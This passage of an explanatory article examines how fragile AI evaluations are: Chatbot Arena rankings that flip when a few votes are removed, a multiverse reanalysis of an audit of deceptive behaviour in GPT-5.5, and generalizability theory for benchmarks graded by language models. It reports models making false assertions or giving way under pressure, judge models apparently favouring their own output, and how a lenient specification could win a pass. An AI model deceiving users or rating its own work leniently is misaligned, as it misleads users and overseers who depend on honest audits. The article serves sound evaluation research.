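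Refitting without those three losses confirms this. B scores ln(900/97) = 2.228 and moves into first place. Removing only two would leave B just behind A, at 2.217. An analyst would need to remove 21 of A's wins to bring it down instead, because A's wins over C are expected and each has little influence.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues' main dataset has 57,477 human votes. Removing two of them, or 0.003%, made two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview, trade places at the top. In those two votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to far weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The swap wasn't due to a shortage of data on the leaders, since GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more contests than any other model.

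Lower boundaries were about as fragile. It took three votes to change the top five and a single vote to change the top ten or the top twenty, though changing the top three took 29. The same check on other data gave these results for first place:

| Dataset | Judges | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
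| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | None (match results) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

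The exact counts vary between analyses. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) needed five removals to change the leader on the main Arena dataset instead of two, and 179 on WebDev Arena instead of 18, perhaps because they handled ties differently. Each count was enough to change the leader in one analysis, but a smaller set of votes may exist that would also do so. Reversing votes worked better than removing them, and three reversals changed Arena's leader.

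MT-bench is the most robust of the language-model rankings. Its 80 questions were written to separate strong models from weak ones, and Huang and colleagues think the careful questions and expert judges explain the result. But MT-bench compares only six models, which leaves less room for a near-tie at the top. To see how much close rivals matter, Huang and colleagues deleted every Arena vote involving the second-placed model. Changing the leader then took 38 votes. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the original votes. Close rivals explain much of Arena's fragility, but probably not all of the difference from MT-bench.

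### A tie or a defect?

One reply is that the two GPT-4 versions were tied, and Huang and colleagues' own results support this. They removed a random 1% of Arena's votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader changed in 23 of them. In the other datasets, the leader never changed. Arena's leader was barely ahead, and an ordinary confidence interval would also have shown this.

In the worked example, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.27 to 0.32. Because the interval includes zero, nobody who saw it would have called A better, so learning that three votes can reverse the lead adds little.

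If A and B each had a thousand times as many votes, with the same win rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.013 and 0.032, and A's lead would be statistically clear. Removing 2,218 of B's losses, only 0.11% of the 2 million votes, would still reverse the order. The interval measures how much the result would vary if Arena collected a fresh random sample from the same voters and prompts, whereas removing the most influential votes shows how far the result depends on a small part of the existing sample.

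Broderick and colleagues explain why more data reduces sampling error but not sensitivity to removing a small fraction of the data. Let σ be the noise in an estimate, defined so that its standard error is σ/√N for N data points. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96σ/√N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. If the influence scores have a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1% of the data moves the estimate by about 0.027σ, however large N is. This shift equals the margin of error at roughly 5,400 data points and is more than three times as large at 57,477. A conclusion is more robust to such removals when the effect is large relative to σ, and a small effect stays fragile even when the statistical model is exactly right.

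In a large enough dataset, someone can therefore always overturn a finding of "no significant difference" by removing a small share of the data. Broderick and colleagues cite a trial of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico, which found no significant effect on business profits. Removing one household changes the sign of the estimate, and removing 15 produces a statistically significant gain. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed 19 votes from the main Arena dataset, which put the 23rd-place model's confidence interval entirely above that of the 22nd-place model. Because they chose which votes to delete by looking at their effect, the intervals no longer have their usual meaning and don't show that the lower-ranked model is better.

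A reversal is stronger evidence of a defect if the votes behind it are faulty. Huang and colleagues examined the two votes behind the reversal they found. One visitor asked how to package Python classes and preferred an incomplete answer from Vicuna-13b. The other, a student, asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred a list of mostly general AI projects. When asked to compare the answers, GPT-5.1 rated GPT-4's as clearly better in both cases. Broderick told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

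A method that looks for surprising losses will find votes that look like mistakes, whether or not they are. The Bradley-Terry model predicts some upsets, just as it predicts that B will lose to C 100 times in 1,000. Deleting only one model's surprising losses would bias the ranking in its favour. To clean the data fairly, Arena would have to review votes without regard to which model they help.

Stronger evidence would be a common cause, such as one person or a software fault behind many of the influential votes. Outsiders can't easily check for this, because Arena's public data do not identify the voters and one person may have voted many times, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) present a formal test of whether a small group has more influence than chance would produce. They split the data into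 blocks, find the largest influence in each, and use these to estimate how large the maximum would normally be. They derived the test for linear regression, so it would need adapting for Arena.

Someone choosing a model may only need to know the size of the lead. If A would beat B in 50.6% of votes, choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference, however many votes it takes to reverse their order. The reversal matters much more to a company that advertises first place, or to a buyer who pays more for the first-place model.

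### Problems spread over many votes

A ranking can also be wrong without depending on any small group of votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out that the Bradley-Terry model assumes unbiased sampling. They accused Arena of favouring large companies, partly by letting them test many variants in private and publish only the best, which Arena's operators disputed. If a developer picks the luckiest of ten variants, the advantage is spread over all of that variant's votes, so removing a handful will not reveal it. Removing votes also doesn't measure the error that comes from the choice of judge and prompt when language models do the voting. Messing measured that error on Arena data.

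Another untested assumption is that one score per model is enough to predict how often it beats each of the others. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines this with 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. It finds that contests between versions of the same model are more one-sided than the scores predict, as if the gap between the scores were 37% larger. This is probably because similar models differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details alone. Correcting for this barely changes the ranking, but it does change the odds. For example, the scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of the 229 contests between them that did not end in a tie.

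The two GPT-4 models at the top of Huang and colleagues' ranking are versions of the same model. Their order depended partly on a few contests with much weaker models, and those contests provide little evidence of which version people prefer. A developer choosing between two such versions would learn more from votes that compare them directly, on prompts like those its customers write.

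## A deception audit: rerunning the test under every reasonable set of choices

The checks on METR's horizons and Arena's ranking mostly reused existing data. This is harder in many safety audits, because language models produce the data as well as grade it. One model writes the test scenarios, another plays the user, and a third judges whether the system under test behaved badly. To find out how much the result depends on these models, an auditor has to swap them and rerun parts of the test.

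In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft reran an audit of deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 under different sets of reasonable choices. Under their baseline choices, GPT-5.5 complied with the rules in 82% of conversations. When they changed the judge, the simulated user or the standard of evidence, the rate ranged from about 80% to 95%.

### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

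The approach comes from psychology. In 2016 a group that included the statistician Andrew Gelman revisited a study reporting that fertility affects the religiosity and politics of single and attached women differently. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, whether a woman who was "dating" was single, and whom to exclude. Gelman's group repeated the analysis under every combination of such decisions they considered reasonable, 120 for the first sample and 210 for the second, and called this a multiverse analysis. In the first sample, the published effect on religiosity was statistically significant in only 7 of the 120 combinations.

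*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) presents this kind of analysis as a plot. The analyst runs every reasonable specification, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and marks below each one the choices that produced it. If the marks for one option bunch together at one end of the curve, that choice has a large effect. A specification is reasonable if it fits the theory, should be statistically valid, and does not duplicate another. For instance, adding 1 to a number before taking its logarithm and adding 1.1 would count as duplicates.

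They tried it on a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Combining the options for five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure femininity, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ran from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the sign the original researchers predicted, but only 37 specifications supported the finding. Critics had already published four letters, each attacking particular choices in the original analysis. The curve made those arguments less important, because changing almost any arbitrary choice made the effect statistically insignificant.

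Simonsohn and colleagues also tested the curve as a whole. They shuffled the hurricanes' names many times and reran the specifications on each shuffled dataset to see what curves chance alone would produce. An AI audit has no names to shuffle, but an auditor can rerun one specification unchanged and see how much the result changes.

### From a written concept to a compliance rate

ASSERT is free software that takes a written description of a behaviour and builds an audit from it. A language model drafts most of the material, and researchers edit the drafts. For deception, it worked like this:

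1. The researchers narrowed the concept. They defined deception as a statement or impression that conflicts with the facts supplied for the scenario, or that claims more certainty, evidence or checking than those facts support. It must also matter to what the user believes or does. It need not be intentional.
2. They turned the definition into ten criteria. Six describe forbidden behaviours: false assertions, misleading omissions, fabricated evidence, false claims by the system about itself, unjustified agreement, and giving way under pressure over several turns. Four describe good behaviour that some situations call for, such as admitting uncertainty.
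3. They crossed the six forbidden behaviours with four conditions. The user relies on the answer, states something false, challenges a contradiction, or asks for an official explanation. xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations, making 120.
4. Grok 4.3 then played the user in each scenario, in a conversation of up to six turns with GPT-5.5.
5. Another copy of GPT-5.5 acted as the judge. For each conversation, it decided which criteria applied and whether GPT-5.5 had met them. A single failed criterion failed the whole conversation.
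6. The compliance rate is the share of conversations that passed.

The baseline rate of 82% is 98 of the 120 conversations. When the same judge graded those conversations five more times, the rate stayed between 81% and 83%. When the researchers reran the conversations three times from the same scenarios, the rate was between 82% and 87%. They use the wider range as the noise floor.

The narrower range is the better one for assessing a change of judge, because changing the judge involves no new conversations. Neither range accounts for chance variation in which scenarios Grok 4.3 wrote. With 98 passes out of 120, an ordinary 90% interval is about 75% to 87%. That interval assumes the scenarios are independent, which is doubtful because one model wrote them all to a common plan.

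### What each choice did to the rate

Most of the alternatives needed only a new grading of the old conversations or a different way of dividing them up:

| What changed | GPT-5.5's compliance rate | New conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, graded again | 81–83% | No |
| Nothing, conversations rerun | 82–87% | Yes |
| Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | No |
| Judge: Grok 4.3 | 95% | No |
| Evidence standard: looser | About 80% | No |
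| Evidence standard: stricter | Above 90% | No |
| Simulated user: GPT-5.5 | Above 90% | Yes |
| Condition: false premise only | 77% | No |
| Condition: official explanation only | 87% | No |

The evidence standard sets how strong the evidence must be before the judge fails a conversation. Under the looser version, the judge fails a criterion on any plausible sign of the forbidden behaviour, while the stricter version requires direct, unambiguous evidence. The baseline is much closer to the looser version. When the results are also split by condition, the same judge gives rates from 73% to 97% for the same system.

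The effect of changing the simulated user is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 may have behaved better with a copy of itself playing the user, or the copy may have pressed less hard, leaving fewer chances to fail. Fogliato and colleagues accept that the higher rate is compatible with both explanations.

The differences between conditions come from very few conversations. Each condition has only 30, so GPT-5.5's pass rates of 77% on false premises and 87% on requests for official explanations are probably 23 and 26 passes. A difference of three passes is weak evidence that false premises are harder for the model.

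The number of criteria matters too, because a conversation fails if it fails any one of them. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria it checks, that these errors are independent, and that all ten criteria apply. A perfectly honest system would then pass about 82% of its conversations (0.98¹⁰), the same as the baseline rate. With twenty criteria, it would pass only about 67%.

In one check, Fogliato and colleagues gave the judges the definition of deception without the ten criteria and asked for one overall verdict per conversation. The result was 84% with both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 as judges, so accumulated small errors are probably not the main reason for the failures. With Grok 4.3 it was 99%, which means the disagreement between judges doesn't come from the list of criteria either.

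### Similar rates from different failures

The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges gave GPT-5.5's conversations similar pass rates, 82% and 80%, but they mostly failed different conversations. GPT-5.5 failed 22 and Opus 4.7 failed 24, with only 10 in common. If they had picked at random, they would have shared 4 or 5. Opus 4.7 more often failed conversations for mild concessions under pressure, and GPT-5.5 for literal factual errors. A developer trying to fix the system's failures would get a substantially different list from each judge.

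Some of that disagreement could be noise, since a judge's verdicts also vary between identical runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a judge compares two models' answers to 500 prompts. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers under eight sets of instructions and reran each set unchanged. With the default instructions, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between runs, but the overall score moved by about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out.

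By comparison, the two judges in the deception audit disagreed on 26 of 120 conversations, or 22%. This rate isn't directly comparable to Arena-Hard's, because Arena-Hard's outcomes include ties and many of its changes were between a tie and a narrow win. Still, a 22% disagreement rate doesn't prove that the judges have different standards. The pattern in what each judge objected to is better evidence, as is the persistence of 15 of the 26 disagreements when the judges gave a single overall verdict.

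To remove this kind of noise, Yorke calculates the excess disagreement between two specifications, which is the share of outcomes that differ between them minus the average share that change when each is rerun. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes but barely moved the overall score. Rerunning changed 21.2% of outcomes under the default instructions and 19.3% under the accuracy-first ones, so the excess disagreement was 6.7 points.

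The noise floor also differs between specifications. When GPT-4.1 had to give a verdict without reasoning first, 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 18% to 21% when it reasoned. It was more consistent partly because it called more ties, and this consistency doesn't make its verdicts more accurate. An auditor who reruns only the baseline and applies its noise floor to every alternative can misjudge which shifts are real.

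Human reviewers don't fully agree either. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* reports that judges typically matched human annotators on 80–90% of cases across more than ten concepts, and that the annotators matched each other on about 90%.

### Which rankings survive a change of judge

Fogliato and colleagues then ran the same 120 scenarios on Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, and had all three models judge all the conversations. These are the compliance rates:

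| Judge | GPT-5.5's rate | Opus 4.7's rate | Grok 4.3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

No ranking of the three systems holds under every judge. GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.7 by 18 points when GPT-5.5 is the judge and loses by 17 when Opus 4.7 is. GPT-5.5 beats Grok 4.3 under two judges and narrowly loses under the third. Opus 4.7 complies more often than Grok 4.3 under all three judges, and this is the only comparison whose direction never changes. The lead is 14, 30 or 2 points depending on the judge, and the 2-point lead amounts to three conversations. As a judge, Grok 4.3 failed only 11 of the 360 conversations, too few to rank the systems.

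GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked themselves first. Earlier research found that language models tend to favour their own output, and that may be happening here. It is also possible that each model doesn't count mild concessions as deceptive, so it both makes them and doesn't flag them. These results can't separate the two explanations, but either is a good reason not to use a system's own model as its only judge.

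Fogliato and colleagues conclude from this that, as a rule of thumb, a gap between two systems should count as decisive only if it is larger than the shift that reasonable alternative specifications produce. GPT-5.5's 18-point lead over Opus 4.7 fails this test, because changing the judge moves the gap by 35 points.

The audit should measure changes in the gap between two systems' rates, because a lenient judge may raise both rates equally without affecting the comparison. Assuming that one system's sensitivity applies to others is also risky. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 as the judge changes GPT-5.5's rate by 2 points and Opus 4.7's by 33.

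Rates can also move a lot while the ranking stays nearly the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tried 12 wordings of the judge's instructions on HarmBench, a test of whether models help with harmful requests. The wording alone moved a model's measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points. But the six models' rankings under different wordings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.89, so two wordings typically disagreed on the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models. The wording therefore matters little for comparing these models, but it could change whether a model's rate falls under a fixed limit.

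The same distinction applies to the deception audit. If a company required 75% compliance, GPT-5.5 would pass under every change in the first table. If it required 90%, GPT-5.5 would fail at the baseline but pass with Grok 4.3 as the judge, GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, or a stricter evidence standard. Someone who wanted a pass could pick any of these and defend the choice.

### Other safety concepts depend on other choices

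To see whether deception was unusual, Fogliato and colleagues ran a smaller version of the analysis on three more concepts: how a system represents disabled people, how it responds to people in crisis, and whether it infers sensitive attributes such as a user's religion. For each, they reran the baseline, changed the judge, and reported the rate separately for different ways of eliciting the behaviour. They also tried a more lenient scoring rule, under which a conversation fails only if the system violates most of the criteria that apply.

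Reruns changed the rates by only a few points for any concept. The choice with the largest effect varied:

- In the deception audit it was the judge, which moved the rate by 15 points.
- For crisis response it was the way of drawing out the behaviour. The worst-case approach and a natural mixture of approaches gave rates more than 30 points apart, while the scoring rule moved the rate by 8.
- Disability representation showed the same pattern in a milder form.
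- For sensitive attributes, no change moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points.

The judge was the most consistent source of large shifts across the concepts, but an auditor who tested only the judge would have missed the largest shift, which was in crisis response. Rates for individual criteria can also differ widely even when the overall rate is stable. In the audit of sensitive attributes, they ranged from 0% to 50%.

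### Who decides what is reasonable

A specification curve contains only the alternatives that somebody thought of and accepted. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that analysts often include options that are not equally good, and that the resulting specifications can far outnumber the justified ones. Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better in every case. Then only 1 of the 32 specifications (3%) is fully justified. With three options per decision, only 1 in 243 (0.4%) is. In either case, an average over all the specifications would mostly reflect poor choices.

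The analyst should sort the decisions before running anything. If a decision's options are equivalent, the analyst should vary them. If one option is better, the analyst should use it and leave the others out. If nobody knows whether one is better, varying them is still worthwhile, but only as exploration.

A dispute over teenagers' well-being shows how much this sorting matters. As Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman recount in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Orben and Przybylski used specification curves in 2019 to argue that digital technology has only a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues reanalysed the same data with their own curve and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. Del Giudice and Gangestad object that the 2019 analysis included more than 15,000 well-being measures made from fragments of questionnaires. They estimate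 that a single item from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole questionnaire. Less reliable measures tend to make a real association look smaller.

Specifications can also test different questions. Twenge and colleagues' result was about girls and social media, while Orben and Przybylski's was about teenagers and digital technology generally, so both could be correct. Rohrer and colleagues describe another case in which political science analyses appeared to give very different answers. When the sociologist Katrin Auspurg settled on one precise question, many of the models no longer made sense, and those models had produced much of the variation.

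Fogliato and colleagues use one written definition of deception throughout and vary only how they measure it, so differences between specifications should come from the measurement. They considered and rejected two narrower definitions. Counting only intentional falsehoods would require evidence of intent that cannot be found in a transcript, and counting only plainly false statements would miss misleading omissions. An auditor concerned with deliberate deception would need a different test, and its results would not belong on this curve.

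This reply works best for the choice of judge, since every judge gets the same conversations and definition. It works less well for the evidence standard, because deciding how much evidence is needed to call a statement deceptive partly defines deception. It hardly works for the simulated user, because GPT-5.5's deception rates with a gentle user and with a pushy one measure different things. An auditor should probably report both rates instead of treating the gap between them as uncertainty. Neither rate establishes how often GPT-5.5 deceives real users, which requires evidence from real use.

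The judges may not be equally good. If people read a sample of the conversations that Grok 4.3 passed and the others failed, and found real deception in most of them, Grok 4.3 would no longer be a reasonable judge. Dropping it would shrink the range of GPT-5.5's rate across judges from 15 points to 2. But it would still be unclear whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 complies more often, because the two remaining judges rank them differently.

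Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating the share of specifications that give a result as the probability that the result is true. Adding two more lenient judges to the audit would put more of the curve above 90% without changing how honest GPT-5.5 is. Rohrer and colleagues value multiverse analysis mainly for criticising and thinking through a result, and advise against taking it too seriously as a way to settle one. Listing the alternatives before seeing any results stops auditors from dropping alternatives whose results they don't like.

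### How the runs multiply

Each added choice multiplies the number of specifications, but the cost depends on which stage of the audit it affects. Fogliato and colleagues tested selected combinations. Here is what testing all of them would take if an auditor started from the baseline and added one choice at a time, with one grading meaning that a judge scores one conversation on every criterion:

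| Choice added | Specifications per system | Conversations | Gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 judges | 3 | 120 | 360 |
| 3 evidence standards | 9 | 120 | 1,080 |
| 2 simulated users | 18 | 240 | 2,160 |
| 2 scoring rules | 36 | 240 | 2,160 |
| 3 models to write scenarios | 108 | 720 | 6,480 |
| 3 systems to compare | 108 | 2,160 | 19,440 |

Using two scoring rules doubles the number of specifications without any new grading, because a computer can apply both rules to the same grades. Changing the scenario writer requires rerunning every later step. Grading every conversation twice, to get a noise floor for each specification, would bring the total to 38,880 gradings.

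Yorke's experiment took 17,000 calls to the judge, and Zhang's took 28,812 judgments. Totals of this size are practical for short tasks but much harder to reach when the system under test is an agent working for hours on each task. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset when there are too many specifications, and Yorke recommends choosing a small set in advance and running each member twice.

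The cheapest first step in an audit like this one is to regrade the existing conversations with other judges. That takes only 240 more gradings here, and it tests the choice of judge, which mattered most consistently. If the judges disagree, people can read the disputed conversations before anyone pays for new ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 graded only 26 of the baseline conversations differently, few enough for one person to read.

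## Benchmarks graded by language models: which source of error to spend money on

Regrading the deception audit showed that the choice of judge mattered, but not how many judges an evaluator should pay for or whether extra scenarios would be a better use of the money. Generalizability theory is a method for answering such questions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends partly on which questions came up and who marked the answers. Similarly, an AI system's score on a benchmark graded by language models depends partly on which scenarios are included and which judges grade the responses.

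### Splitting a score into its sources

The theory treats every test as a sample. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that people usually care how a model would do across all the items and judges the evaluator might have used, not just the ones in a particular test. Each source of variation, such as items, judges or prompt wordings, is called a facet, and the part of the variance in scores that comes from it is its variance component.

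To estimate the components, the evaluator crosses the facets, which means that every system answers every item and every judge grades every answer. If one judge graded only the maths and another only the essays, nobody could tell a harsh judge from a hard subject. With a crossed design, each grade splits into parts:

grade = overall average + system + item + judge + system×item + system×judge + item×judge + remainder

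The judge part is how harsh or lenient a judge is in general. The parts with a × are interactions. A judge that gives higher scores to one system's style produces a system×judge interaction. The deception audit also had one, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each came first when it was the judge. The remainder contains the three-way interaction and the noise between identical runs. An evaluator can separate the two only by grading each answer more than once.

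Averaging divides each variance component by the number of times the evaluation samples it. With N items and J judges, the item component is divided by N, the judge component by J, and the item×judge component by N × J. Adding items therefore shrinks the item and item×judge terms but leaves the judge term unchanged.

Which sources of error matter depends on the conclusion. When the same judges grade two systems on the same items, hard items and harsh judges affect both systems equally, so their effects cancel out of the comparison. They do affect a conclusion about a single system, such as whether its failure rate is under 1%.

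Once evaluators have estimated the components, they can do a design study, in which they put any values of N and J into the formula to predict the precision of an evaluation that nobody has run.

### Why more items cannot rescue a single judge

For comparing systems, the two formulas are:

error variance = (system×item) / N + (system×judge) / J + remainder / (N × J)

reliability = system variance / (system variance + error variance)

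Reliability is the share of variance in systems' average grades that comes from real differences between the systems. By convention, 0.8 is good enough.

With one judge, J = 1. As N grows, the first and third error terms shrink towards zero, but the system×judge term has no N in it. Reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

single-judge ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system×judge variance)

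Suppose grades run from 0 to 5, the system variance is 0.06, and the system×judge variance is 0.04. The ceiling is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60, however many items the evaluator adds. If a judge gives one system an extra 0.2 points for style on every item, the average over a million items still includes those 0.2 points.

To see how much precision a budget buys, suppose also that the system×item variance is 0.30 and the remaining variance is 0.60. The last column gives the smallest statistically significant gap between two systems.

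| Items | Judges | Gradings per system | Reliability | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.73 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.58 | 0.57 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 points |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.55 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.79 | 0.35 points |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.34 points |

Two judges with 30 items do as well as one judge with 3,000 items. Adding judges also helps only up to a point, since with 30 items even an unlimited number of judges would reach 0.86. The best split of 300 gradings is somewhere between many judges with few items and few judges with many items.

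The single-judge ceiling applies only if the conclusion is supposed to hold for other judges. In the rare case where someone wants to know how GPT-4 in particular would grade the systems, they can treat the judge as fixed and its grading tendencies as part of what the test measures.

### A safety benchmark where the judges dominate

Messing did a design study on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work. The study used 141 answers that four AI systems gave to 36 prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Three judges graded whether each answer was safe, eight times for each combination of five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is). The 50,760 gradings cost about $12 in total.

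Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety rate, the item×judge interaction for 16.7%, and the wording×judge interaction for 12.4%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

These are shares of the variance of the average, and the shares for a single grade differ greatly. Averaging over 141 items divides the item×judge component by 141 but does not reduce the judge component. The shares above therefore imply that the item×judge component of a single grade is about 54 times the judge component. Judges disagree mostly about particular answers, and averaging largely cancels out that disagreement, but it does not cancel out slight differences in their overall strictness.

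An April 2026 version of the paper reported shares for single grades, and the item×judge interaction had the largest, at 43.9%. Those figures suit someone filtering answers one at a time, while the later version's figures suit someone reporting a safety rate.

The cheapest design has one judge, one wording and one run. Using three judges and three wordings costs 9 times as much and cuts the standard error by 49%. The full design, with three judges, five wordings and eight runs, costs 120 times as much as the cheapest one and cuts the standard error by only a few percentage points more.

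Paying for extra wordings makes sense even though wording itself contributes so little, because the judges react differently to the same rewording. Messing's shares appear to describe the full design, which has already averaged over 15 pairs of judge and wording. A rough calculation from those shares suggests that the wording×judge interaction would be the largest term in an evaluation with one judge and one wording.

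At Messing's prices, even the design that costs 9 times as much comes to about 30 cents, which is affordable without a design study. Cost ratios between designs matter more when the judge is an expensive model reading hours of an agent's work.

Three judges are also very few for estimating how much judges differ. If strictness is normally distributed, a 95% interval for the variance between judges runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate. The 141 items cover far fewer prompts, because most prompts appear four times, once for each system. The conclusion that judges matter more than wording is plausible, but a different set of three judges could give quite different percentages.

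On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a program marks the answers, so judges add no error. The questions accounted for 72.2% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for 2.7%. The best plan was to use every available question before adding wordings. In Messing's simulations, this halved the estimation error compared with spending the same budget on a single wording.

Noise from judges also rewards developers who test many variants and publish the best. Messing estimated how much luck adds to a score on Chatbot Arena if a developer picks the best of 27 equally good variants, each with 3,464 votes. With human voters, the gain is about 10 points on Arena's rating scale. If one judge with one wording replaces the voters, the gain is 41 points, enough to make one of two equal models appear to win 56% of the time. With three judges and five wordings, the gain falls to 7 points.

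### Better judges, and a better question to ask them

Messing's analysis has no system×judge term, so it cannot show how well a benchmark distinguishes between systems. Anand (2026) measured that term in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using about 350,000 judgments. In the main part of the study, nine judges graded 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three well-known benchmarks and one set that Anand built.

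For MT-Bench, the single-judge ceiling was 0.600 when Anand counted all nine judges and 0.798 with only the six current ones. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge reached through a different provider. With 30 items, dropping them also cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 25 to 5. Anand treats the six as the main panel because nobody would use the other three today. That is reasonable, but it means a reliability figure is of little use unless the evaluator also names the judges it covers.

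Extra copies of one judge model add almost nothing, so an evaluator has to pay for different models. For the copied judge, switching the model's provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement about the systems as switching between current models did.

Changing the grading instructions helped about as much as changing the judges. Anand graded MT-Bench prompts with a generic rubric, then regraded them with the benchmark's own template, its 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. With the same eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, which matches the figure for the six current judges only by coincidence. The number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3.

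The better template costs nothing apart from somewhat longer prompts. No number of extra items could have done the same for a single judge using the generic rubric. But Anand changed the template, the scale and the reference answers at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

With the better template, a reliability of 0.75 takes either 30 items and two judges or 77 items and one judge. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges or, with one judge, 209 items. With one judge, the number of items needed rises without limit as the target nears the ceiling, and no number is enough for 0.80.

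The largest improvement came from asking the judge which of two answers is better instead of asking for a grade. Anand compared each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, using 24 items and four judges. The system variance was 0.0801 and the system×judge variance was 0.0011, so the ceiling was 0.986. The 95% interval, based on just 11 systems, runs from 0.934 to 1.000.

In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers also biases the result. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Showing every pair in both orders removes this bias from the average but doubles the number of judge calls. Anand audited published papers that compare systems with a judge and found that only about 16% reported controlling the order.

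The ceiling of 0.986 is high partly because the systems were so unequal, with win rates from 10% to 87%. Putting 0.0011 into the formula for the smallest detectable gap shows that a single judge, even with unlimited items, cannot separate two systems whose win rates differ by less than about 9 points. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7 points. Comparing two well-matched systems therefore still requires several judges, even with the better question.

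Published improvements on graded benchmarks can also be too small to detect. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and all 80 items, the smallest detectable gap was 0.54 points under the generic rubric and the nine-judge panel, and none of the 17 improvements was that large.

Evaluators can also raise the system variance by choosing items on which systems differ. Anand had a judge outside the panel grade five systems on 71 candidate items and kept the 38 with the widest spread. On the chosen items, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in grades, compared with about 4.5% on MT-Bench. But the interactions also grew, so the ceiling with nine judges was 0.746, below Arena-Hard's 0.792. Items chosen this way are good for ranking systems, but they don't represent any real mix of tasks, so a score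 on them is a poor guide to how often a system will fail in use.

### Whether the wording of a prompt matters

Messing's figures for wording seem to contradict a large body of research. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi et al., 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is long out of date, but *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reports that harmless changes to a prompt can account for up to half of the variance in a current open model's performance, and for over 25% in commercial models.

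Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Messing reworded the judge's instructions on AILuminate, while Sclar et al. and Romanou et al. changed the prompts given to the tested model.

Romanou and colleagues' shares also describe single answers, each right or wrong, while Messing's describe the average over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions, and wording causes half of the variance in single answers. If a new wording changes answers independently and about equally often in each direction, the average typically moves by only about one point, because the changes mostly cancel, as they did in Yorke's reruns.

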